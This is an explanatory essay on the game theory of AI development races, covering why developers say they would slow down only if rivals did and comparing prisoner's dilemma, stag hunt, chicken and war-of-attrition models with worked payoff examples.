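# Commitment problems in AI races: why no developer wants to stop first

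## The argument that nobody can afford to stop first

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and the heads of several say they would slow down if their rivals did. The companies have occasionally paused parts of the work, but each keeps building. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that every party would prefer fails because someone would later gain by breaking it and nothing prevents that.

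In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company was willing to pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. He added that a stop by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an account of the exchange by the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that it is easy to say you would support such a pause when nobody expects the other companies to agree any time soon.

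Hassabis also shared a stage at Davos with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis thought it would take five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, but that they couldn't simply slow down to it because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. At the end, the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for a later arrival. "I would prefer that," Hassabis replied. "I think that would be better for the world." Both the Forum's transcript and the one in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) attribute this reply to Hassabis, although Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s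 too busy to help* and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), attribute it to Amodei.

### Who is racing

Hassabis named two contests at Davos, one between the companies and one between the United States and China. The companies at or near the front include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and they are close enough that the order can change within a year. The moderator noted that a year earlier people had seen Google DeepMind as lagging OpenAI, and that the picture now looked quite different. A developer with a two-month lead could not halt for six months and still set the frontier, meaning the capability level of the most advanced developer at a given time, though one several years ahead could. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing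 down alone would cede the frontier to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) are closing the gap.

The contest between companies may be much easier to call off than the one between states. Amodei's remark about enforcement concerned states. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. But he was describing a single, friendly rival, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not on the stage. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios reported that the signatories also see a problem within the industry, where "intense competitive pressure" means that no lab can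 ease off by itself.

### The premises

Stated in full, the argument has five premises. A "developer" can be a company or a state.

1. Each advance at the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that would strike every developer, whoever caused it.
2. Each developer would rather that all stopped than that all continued.
3. A developer that stops alone loses its position and stays exposed to the risk.
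4. No developer can bind itself to stop.
5. No developer can see soon enough, or trust firmly enough, that the others will stop.

Therefore each developer continues, though all would rather not.

The shared risk that the companies talk about most is loss of control. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that such a trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened and might never happen, but that it might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems hold to the aims their makers intend), as putting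 the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

These are well-placed people's guesses about a quantity nobody has measured. The Internet Governance Project (2026) rejects the argument's first step and has published research disputing that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, developers are in a fast and expensive commercial race of a familiar kind.

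The claim that every developer would prefer a joint stop is hard to establish. Wright's point about cheap talk applies to all statements of that preference, and the statements are often weaker than a wish to stop. In the sentence that Scientific American quotes, Anthropic calls it good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but a developer can want that option without wanting to use it yet. In their petition, employees do not ask any company to slow down at the moment, Fortune (2026) noted, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they don't want a pause. The evidence supports the weaker claim that developers would rather advance only as fast as safety work does than race at full speed. The argument can still work with that preference if "slow down" replaces "stop", but the developers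 then also have to agree on how slow is slow enough.

Some people would reject even a joint stop because of what it would take to police one. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak described a training ban at the same panel as "an exhaustive surveillance state". Anyone who thinks that outcome is worse than the present race rejects the second premise but can still accept the danger. Another problem is insincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states.

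There is less dispute about the disadvantage of stopping alone, at least among those who would bear it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to enact but would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same point about countries in starker terms, saying that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This testimony is a little less credible because a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to describe stopping as futile.

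Antitrust law may prevent developers from binding themselves by contract, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products resembles a cartel (Felstead, 2026). No court could enforce such an agreement between the United States and China. Neither problem had been resolved when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026 and Hassabis endorsed the direction. It was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

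Another question is what each developer can know about the others. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, Anthropic would hold back only if the other leading labs did the same and their restraint could be verified. Bessent says America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is a forecast about a rival's conduct, and a Chinese official who made the same forecast about America would have the same reason to continue, even if neither of them was aggressive or wrong about the danger.

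### How this differs from an ordinary race

Suppose two drug companies are racing for a patent. The winner gets the patent, the loser loses the money it spent, and patients get the drug. A company that sees it will lose can drop out to limit its losses. People may complain that such a race wastes effort, but it doesn't risk destroying both companies.

Fudenberg and Koh add a shared risk of disaster to this picture. In their model, two firms advance a technology. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. But as the frontier moves, it raises the chance of a disaster that permanently sets all profits to zero, and the danger ends only once both firms have stopped. Dropping out therefore does not limit a firm's losses, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits and an accident in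 the rival's laboratory can still ruin it. A firm that wins the race faces the same risk of disaster. The main question is then how far the two firms will push the technology before both stop, and who comes first matters much less than it does with patents.

The model includes only the danger from developing the technology, not from using it. It also treats only the most advanced system as dangerous, so a trailing developer's work adds no risk until it takes the lead. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing systems already on sale would model the race differently.

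### A worked example

The vocabulary of game theory is easiest to learn from an example. In this one, two equal developers, A and B, each decide once and for all whether to stop or continue. The numbers are invented.

A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here it is the present value of the developer's future profits. Discounting means counting later profits for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a profit of 10 a year for ever is worth 10/0.05 = 200 today. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, if it has not happened already. At a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance that the disaster has not yet happened falls to one half after about fourteen years. Since the disaster wipes out all later profits, adding this hazard has the same effect on the payoff as raising the discount rate by 5 percentage points, so the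 same 10 a year is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.05) = 100.

If both stop, each earns 10 a year and faces no hazard. If both continue, their advances cancel out, so each still earns 10 a year but faces the 5% hazard. If only one continues, it earns 16 a year and the other earns 4. The hazard remains in that case because one active developer is enough to advance the frontier. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

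| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 200, 200 | 40, 160 |
| A continues | 160, 40 | 100, 100 |

A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B continues, A's best reply is to continue, for a payoff of 100 rather than 40. Continuing would be better even if A lost only a little position by stopping, because B keeps the hazard at 5% whatever A does, so stopping alone makes A no safer. (In reality, one fewer racer might reduce the danger somewhat, and a small loss could then be worth accepting.) If B stops, A's best reply is to stop too, for 200 rather than 160.

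An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this table, both stopping is an equilibrium and so is both continuing, even though each developer does twice as well when both stop. Doubt about whether the other will stop could keep both developers continuing. If A has to choose without seeing B's choice, it expects to do better by stopping only if it thinks the chance that B will stop is above 60%.

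Without that doubt, the trap disappears. If B would see A stop at once and could then respond, B's best reply would be to stop too. A knows this, so A can stop first and expect 200 without a contract. Fudenberg and Koh prove much more generally that when firms observe each other's stops perfectly and immediately, and their rationality is common knowledge, competition advances the frontier only a bounded distance in every equilibrium. So when the danger is high, the inability to sign a binding deal does not by itself keep developers racing. The argument also needs its last premise, about what developers can see and whom they can trust.

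If the hazard falls to 2% a year, continuing against a stopped rival is worth 16/0.07, or about 229, which is more than the 200 from stopping together. Against a rival that continues, continuing is worth about 143 and stopping about 57. Continuing is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Both developers would still be better off if both stopped, with 200 each instead of 143, but quick observation no longer helps, because if B saw A stop, B would still do better by continuing. Both would stop only under an agreement that B could not break. Transformer and Axios both call the AI race as a whole a prisoner's dilemma, but with these payoffs the description fits only while the hazard stays below 3% a year.

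## Which game the developers are playing

A and B played one game when the hazard was 5% a year and a different one when it was 2%. Game theorists distinguish such games by how a player ranks four payoffs. A developer gets R (the reward) if both stop, T (the temptation) if it races while the other stops, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it stops while the other races.

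A prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. Racing is the dominant strategy because T > R and P > S, but both developers would be better off if both stopped. A and B were in this position when the hazard was 2%. Each has little reason to trust the other's promise to stop unless someone enforces it, since a developer gains most by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own.

In a stag hunt the order is R > T > P > S, though some definitions let T equal P. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Neither developer gains by continuing when its rival stops, so an agreement needs no enforcement. It needs only assurance, which means each developer is confident that the other will stop. A and B were in a stag hunt when the hazard was 5%.

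Chicken has the order T > R > S > P. Two drivers head straight at each other. If one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither does, both die. Both racing is now the worst outcome, so a developer would stop if it were sure the other wouldn't. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one developer stops and the other races on. Each therefore tries to make the other stop, perhaps by spending money it can't recover or by announcing that it will never stop. A joint slowdown is fragile because each developer would do better by racing while the other held back.

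### The same payoffs at different risks

Suppose a joint stop is worth 50 to each developer. If only one races, it gets 100 and the one that stops gets 10. If both race, they share the prize and get 50 each. In either case, a disaster would leave both with nothing, and its probability is p with one racer and q with two. The expected payoffs are then T = 100(1 − p) for racing alone, R = 50 for a joint stop, P = 50(1 − q) when both race and S = 10(1 − p) for stopping alone.

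| Chance of disaster | T: race alone | R: both stop | P: both race | S: stop alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = 0.2 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = q = 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 4 | Stag hunt |
| p = 0.2, q = 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 8 | Chicken |

A developer whose rival stops does better by racing as long as p is below 0.5. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 50(1 − q) is more than 10(1 − p), which is true whenever p and q are equal and below 1. Even at p = q = 0.99, a developer whose rival races expects 0.5 from racing and 0.1 from stopping.

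The game becomes chicken only if a second racer makes disaster much more likely. If each of two programmes independently had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 36%. But with these payoffs, stopping alone is better than joining the race only when q is above 84%. So the chicken row makes sense only if the rivalry itself is dangerous, for example because the developers skip tests to stay ahead, or because two states might go to war over the lead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The table shows, however, that the same race can be any of the three games.

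### RAND's model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, works out the conditions for a contest between two countries to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economically and militarily important work.

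Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of losing control of the system, of misuse and of war between great powers.

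When both keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for a prisoner's dilemma:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning from moving faster, multiplied by what winning is worth compared with losing. If c is larger than this product, the countries are in what RAND calls a coordination game, here with the payoffs of a stag hunt.

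With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c = 10, accelerating alone gives 70, joint caution 60, joint acceleration 50 and lone caution 30, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 30, the dilemma disappears because accelerating alone gives only 50, while joint caution still gives 60. It would also disappear if c stayed at 10 but the prize shrank enough, or if speed gave a small enough advantage. Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium in all these cases, because a country whose rival accelerates loses c even if it is cautious.

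Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, largely because they assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They list this among the assumptions that later work might change. If c were 10 with one country accelerating and 40 with two, the invented values would give chicken, with payoffs of 70, 60, 30 and 20. One of the countries also still builds AGI in their baseline, so we can learn more from the model about pacing than about a pause.

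In a second version the countries collect returns from lesser systems, round after round, until AGI arrives. Let n be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Let C be the return to each country when both are cautious, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace at the outset, joint caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

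With the invented values and c = 10, the bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by a little over 1. If the chance is 50%, C has to exceed F by more than 10, so caution gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer. It is also doubtful whether C exceeds F at all, because a developer that accelerates alone will usually have the better product to sell. The condition is easier to meet if the countries can punish each other by agreeing that both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. When AGI is remote enough, caution then only has to give a higher payoff than joint acceleration, but each country has to notice what the other is doing.

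### Whether the dangers add up

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer heard the same disagreement at a workshop in October 2026, where some people called the decision to start recursive self-improvement a prisoner's dilemma and others objected. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reduces the question to a single number, r, the expected damage that each process does to each developer. A developer that starts a process gains 1. If neither starts, both get 0.

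If the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, for example, a developer gets 1/4 if it alone starts, −1/2 if both start, and −3/4 if only the other starts. At r = 3/2, a developer hurts itself by starting, whatever the other does, so both abstain without any agreement. At r = 1/4, both start and each gets 1/2, which is better than if neither had started. Game theorists call this case deadlock, and it contradicts premise 2, the preference for a joint stop.

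But a second process may not add to the danger. Perhaps such a process always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. Conitzer shows that r = 3/2 then gives a stag hunt, in which a developer that expects the other to start might as well start too. He compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if he lived there alone. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other may as well light his own, since they won't change whether the house burns. Conitzer finds it strange that both would end up lighting candles when neither has to. His best explanation is that they were in the habit of lighting tiny candles, and then one day the shop had only huge ones.

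When the risks aren't additive, Conitzer's game is never a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers prefer to race whenever r is below 1. His model differs from RAND's because his developers each create something new, while RAND's countries compete for a fixed prize, so joint acceleration wins them nothing and leaves them worse off by c. Letting each developer create something new would also change the worked example. If joint racing produced 80 for each developer instead of 50, then at q = 0.2 each would expect 64, and both would rather race than stop. Premise 2 would then hold only if q were above 0.375.

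The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure. In each round, two players get 2 each if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, so a single round is a deadlock. But unsafe play also adds to a player's private risk of losing their whole total. Two players who always act safely expect 59 each, while two who always act unsafely expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, so they do worse once the risk is above about 13%. The same developer could therefore be in a deadlock if it looks only at the next product launch and in a prisoner's dilemma if it looks ten years ahead.

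### Developers who see different risks

The countries in RAND's model perceive the same risks and rewards. Real developers perceive them differently, so they are playing different games. Suppose that in the worked example A thinks p and q are both 0.2, while B thinks they are both 0.6. A will race whatever B does. B would stop if A did, but B can work out that A will race. Against a racing A, B expects 20 from racing and 4 from stopping, so it races too.

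Assurance doesn't help here, because A isn't racing out of fear of B. B could try to convince A that the danger is greater, or it could propose an enforceable deal. A should want that deal too, since it values a joint stop at 50 and the race at only 40. Either way, the lower of the two risk estimates determines which kind of agreement they need.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. A pausing state can still win, so "pause" here means putting safety first more than it means halting. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and a pausing state that wins has none. The model measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. Its formulas imply that once this multiple exceeds about 1.6, two equally capable states in a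 winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, would each pause if assured that the other would too. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the threshold would fall to about 0.8. In the winner-takes-all contest, once the multiple exceeds about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, because in this model a pausing state that wins prevents the disaster.

If one state has a lead, so that it would win 88% of the time when both choose the same policy, the result depends on the harm at stake. When that harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The laggard has more to gain from taking the risk, even if both states agree completely about the danger. The researchers' argument about what states will do depends on what states perceive. *The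 Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### The case that it is not a prisoner's dilemma

In the worked example, a disaster takes away only what a developer stood to gain, but most people would consider extinction worse than gaining nothing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, counts extinction as a loss. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. If someone does, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of the system, and then both lose D. If the chance of losing control is q, a developer that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D).

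If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of doom above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The teacher was answering Hunter Ash, a commentator who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash is about right if doom is as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, and Hassabis has called the risk "probably non-negligible". In the worked example, where the threshold is 50%, those figures would leave the developers in a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, they are at or near the threshold.

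How bad it would be to lose the race affects how sure a developer needs to be that its rival will stop, but not the threshold. With W = 1, D = 9 and q = 0.2, a developer should stop if it thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to stop. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that figure rises to 71%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory and someone who doesn't could both be in a stag hunt, but the first would be much harder to reassure.

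The ratio of D to W is the weakest part of the argument because nobody can measure it. One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing has an enormous stake in getting it soon. For him W could be nearly as large as D, so the dilemma would return even if the risk were quite high.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had reached a similar result earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She starts with an arms race in which a player loses 1 by building, and a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. She then adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys 10 for each player. Building alone is now worth −1, building together −6, abstaining while the other builds −10, and abstaining together 0, so each player does best by doing what the other does.

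She also tried a case that seems to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of being first. But half the value of that player's safety work carries over to the rival. In her spreadsheet, the player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of beating it. This case drops the assumption that stopping alone does nothing about the danger. Grace says the models are flawed in many ways, and the result depends on the rival using the other side's research.

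*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. For example, chess champions may be playing chess with great determination in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't conclude that this is wise just because other cities are doing it.

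She is right that the speed of the race is not evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, since developers in a stag hunt who distrust each other race just as hard. But even if a rival is racing by mistake, the best response in a stag hunt is to race too. Her distinction matters most for persuasion. A developer that has misjudged its own interests might change course if someone showed it the error, but a developer racing in a prisoner's dilemma has not made that error.

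### Whether there is a lasting prize

All of these models include a gap between winning and losing, which some critics think is small. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and manufacturers got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He argues that a two-year lag in AI usually means having slightly worse AI.

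Alexander allows for one exception, a fast takeoff in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes unbeatable. That speed would also leave no time to correct the system between versions, so winning the race would matter most when it was most likely to kill the winner. He objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology to dismiss the danger, then call it a race to refuse any delay. He was sceptical of fast takeoffs and wrote before GPT-5 was released. Companies have since begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, as Conitzer notes, so the exception now deserves more weight than Alexander gave it.

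The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the leader's knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without disclosing its methods. The release still showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, but they depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improving AI would give a durable lead only if its returns were exponential. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

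Suppose that in the worked example a lone racer gets 60 instead of 100, and the stopper gets 40 instead of 10. At p = q = 0.2, the lone racer expects 48, which is less than the 50 from a joint stop. With these payoffs, the 20% risk that produced a prisoner's dilemma produces a stag hunt. If Arbel and Tokson are right, even people with fairly low estimates of the danger should be open to a joint slowdown.

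But their argument works better for states than for companies. A company can profit from a lead without dominating the world. If it falls six months behind, it may lose customers, researchers and investors, and it can't be sure of getting them back once the technology has spread.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large lead would let one superpower impose its will on another. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He points out that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to win for its owner, in which case racing would be just as dangerous, with much less to gain.

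### When losing looks worse than the risk

Those who want to race disagree most about that prize. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case is that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate the world), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. The illustrative payoff matrix for this view is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing alone worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and lone restraint 0.

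Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essays have reportedly influenced policy in Washington, thinks arms control would be extremely unstable at this point because breaking out would be too easy and too rewarding. Vice President Vance has warned that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson also quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, who considers moving too slowly riskier than imperfect alignment. Grace has heard a subtler argument for racing from friends. They say that even if racing will probably kill everyone, it matters a great deal whose values win in the worlds where people survive, because the whole future is at stake there.

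*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls Aschenbrenner's worry about lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence could aid coercion and manipulation. But an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, which reduces the value of winning. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before the United States developed superintelligence, and the risk of such a war reduces that value further.

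Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most rigorous version of the case for racing, although he treats the outcome as a tragedy. In his model, the second developer to deploy AGI gets almost nothing. A disaster would hit both developers whoever caused it, so a developer comparing deploying with waiting counts the same harm on both sides, and it cancels out. This creates what he calls a "suicide region", in which developers deploy even though they expect a net loss. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected net loss while developers remain just as willing to deploy. Tan contrasts this with RAND's model, where a severe enough potential disaster makes joint caution stable. He says RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which the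 rival accelerates by default.

The same cancellation occurs in the worked example when p equals q, but only against a rival that races. When a developer compares racing alone with a joint stop, only racing can lead to disaster, so a bigger disaster makes racing less attractive. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also think a country can influence its opponent's choice, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

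## The cost of stopping first and the reward for stopping last

In the games so far, each developer has chosen once between stopping and racing. A real developer can also wait to stop until its rival has stopped. Waiting can be the most attractive choice, because the danger ends when the last developer stops, and that developer keeps the better technology. The third premise of the argument is that a developer that stops alone loses its position and stays exposed to the risk. How much it loses depends on how long it stays alone, so testing the premise requires a model that includes time.

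### The war of attrition

A war of attrition is a contest in which everyone loses something by waiting and the one who gives up last gains most. The biologist Maynard Smith (1974) studied it to explain animal contests in which the opponents display at each other without fighting, and the one that continues longer wins. He concluded that how long an animal persists should vary widely, either between animals or in the same animal at different times, and should follow a negative exponential distribution.

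A simple example shows why the distribution is exponential. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and each month of waiting costs each contestant $10. Waiting another month is worth the cost only if the rival has at least a 10% chance of giving up in that month. If the chance were higher, both would hold out, and if it were lower, both would quit now. So when the two behave alike, each must give up at a steady rate of 10% a month, however long the contest has lasted. On average, each is prepared to hold out for ten months and spend $100, the full value of the prize. The contest ends when either gives up, which takes five months on average. By then each has spent an average of $50 for an even chance of winning $100, so the expected gain is zero.

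There are also lopsided equilibria. If both contestants expect A never to give up, B should quit at once, and the contest ends before either incurs losses from holding out. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that when the contestants have private information, there is in general a continuum of lopsided equilibria, and that a visible difference with no effect on anyone's payoff can support very unequal behaviour. A reputation for caution can therefore put an AI developer at a disadvantage, because if everyone expects it to stop first, its rivals have a reason to hold out until it does.

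An AI race differs from Maynard Smith's contest in both the harm from waiting and the winner's reward. The main harm from waiting for the other developer to stop is a chance of disaster for both sides. The developer that stops last gains whatever lead it builds after the other has stopped, and the one that stopped first keeps its existing business.

### When each firm sees the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* combines this kind of waiting with a risk of disaster that both firms face until both have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms start level and advance at the same speed. A firm that stops can never restart, so its technology level equals the time it has spent in the race.

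Suppose a firm expects its rival's technology to stay where it is. Developing a little longer raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If another month would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, the firm should continue. It should stop once the hazard rate, here the chance of disaster per month, reaches the monthly growth rate of its profits.

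When each firm instantly sees the other stop, the frontier halts between two levels in every equilibrium. The lower level is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. The upper level, the ceiling, is where a firm would stop if it always assumed that its rival would advance no further. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe this firm as persistently and mistakenly believing that its rival is about to stop. The firm is too optimistic because its rival is advancing just as fast, so it never wins the market share it hopes for.

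One of their examples has an explicit formula for the ceiling. A firm with technology x, whose rival has technology y, earns a sum that grows with its own technology at rate β, multiplied by its market share:

profit = A₀ × e^(βx) × e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy))

Here A₀ sets the size of the market, and γ measures how strongly customers favour the more advanced firm. When the firms are level, a little more development raises a firm's profit at rate β through the better product and at rate γ/2 through the share it would take from a frozen rival. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. The ceiling comes where λ₀e^(κt) has risen to β + γ/2:

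ceiling = (1/κ) × log((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.2 and time measured in years, the ceiling is 2.5 × log 1.5, or about 1.0 year, without rivalry (γ = 0). With γ = 1, it rises to 2.5 × log 4, or about 3.5 years. The accumulated hazard gives a 22% chance of disaster before the firms stop without rivalry, and a 78% chance with γ = 1.

The extra two and a half years leave both firms worse off. Level firms split the market evenly whatever γ is, so if they had to stop at the same moment, both would want to stop at 1.0. Suppose each earns 0.5 a year at the start and discounts at 10%. If neither ever began the race, each would be worth 5.0. Stopping together at 1.0 raises this to about 5.3, but racing to 3.5 lowers it to about 3.6. Competition therefore moves the frontier only a bounded distance when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, but that distance can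 be long enough that both would have been better off never starting.

Neither firm stops at 1.0, because the other would not follow. If one firm stopped there, the other would do best to continue alone to about 2.3 and take 79% of the market. The firm that continued would then make a yearly profit of about 1.6, compared with 0.7 if both had stopped at 1.0. The firm that stopped first would make about 0.3.

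At 3.5 the same firm would follow its rival in stopping, because the hazard is now so high that it would rather stop than extend its lead, even over a rival that has already stopped. So a firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will stop too. Stopping secures an even split and ends the danger. The firm would gain less by going on, even if its rival stopped, and in fact the rival would go on too. Both firms can work this out, so neither goes past the ceiling. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because it works backwards from the follower's choice. It also applies to more than two firms, because each one that stops can count on the rest to follow in turn.

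With γ = 1, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the ceiling and stop together. When γ is above about 1.8, the firm that stops first does so earlier and accepts second place, and its rival also stops before reaching the ceiling. A more dangerous technology lowers the ceiling. If λ₀ were 0.8 or more in the example with γ = 1, neither firm would develop the technology any further.

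There is not always a ceiling, though. If the hazard stays constant and below β + γ/2, a firm always gains by continuing after its rival stops, so it has no reason to follow. The two developers in the table at the start were in this position when the hazard was 2% a year.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer can halt a training run without outsiders noticing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that news of a stop reaches rivals after a random lag, which averages 1/ω at detection rate ω. The news is conclusive, but until it arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

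During the lag, the firm that stopped first keeps losing profits to its rival, and the hazard continues. To quantify this, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler profit function, in which a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so a firm that learns its rival has stopped will stop at once, and the only open question is which firm stops first.

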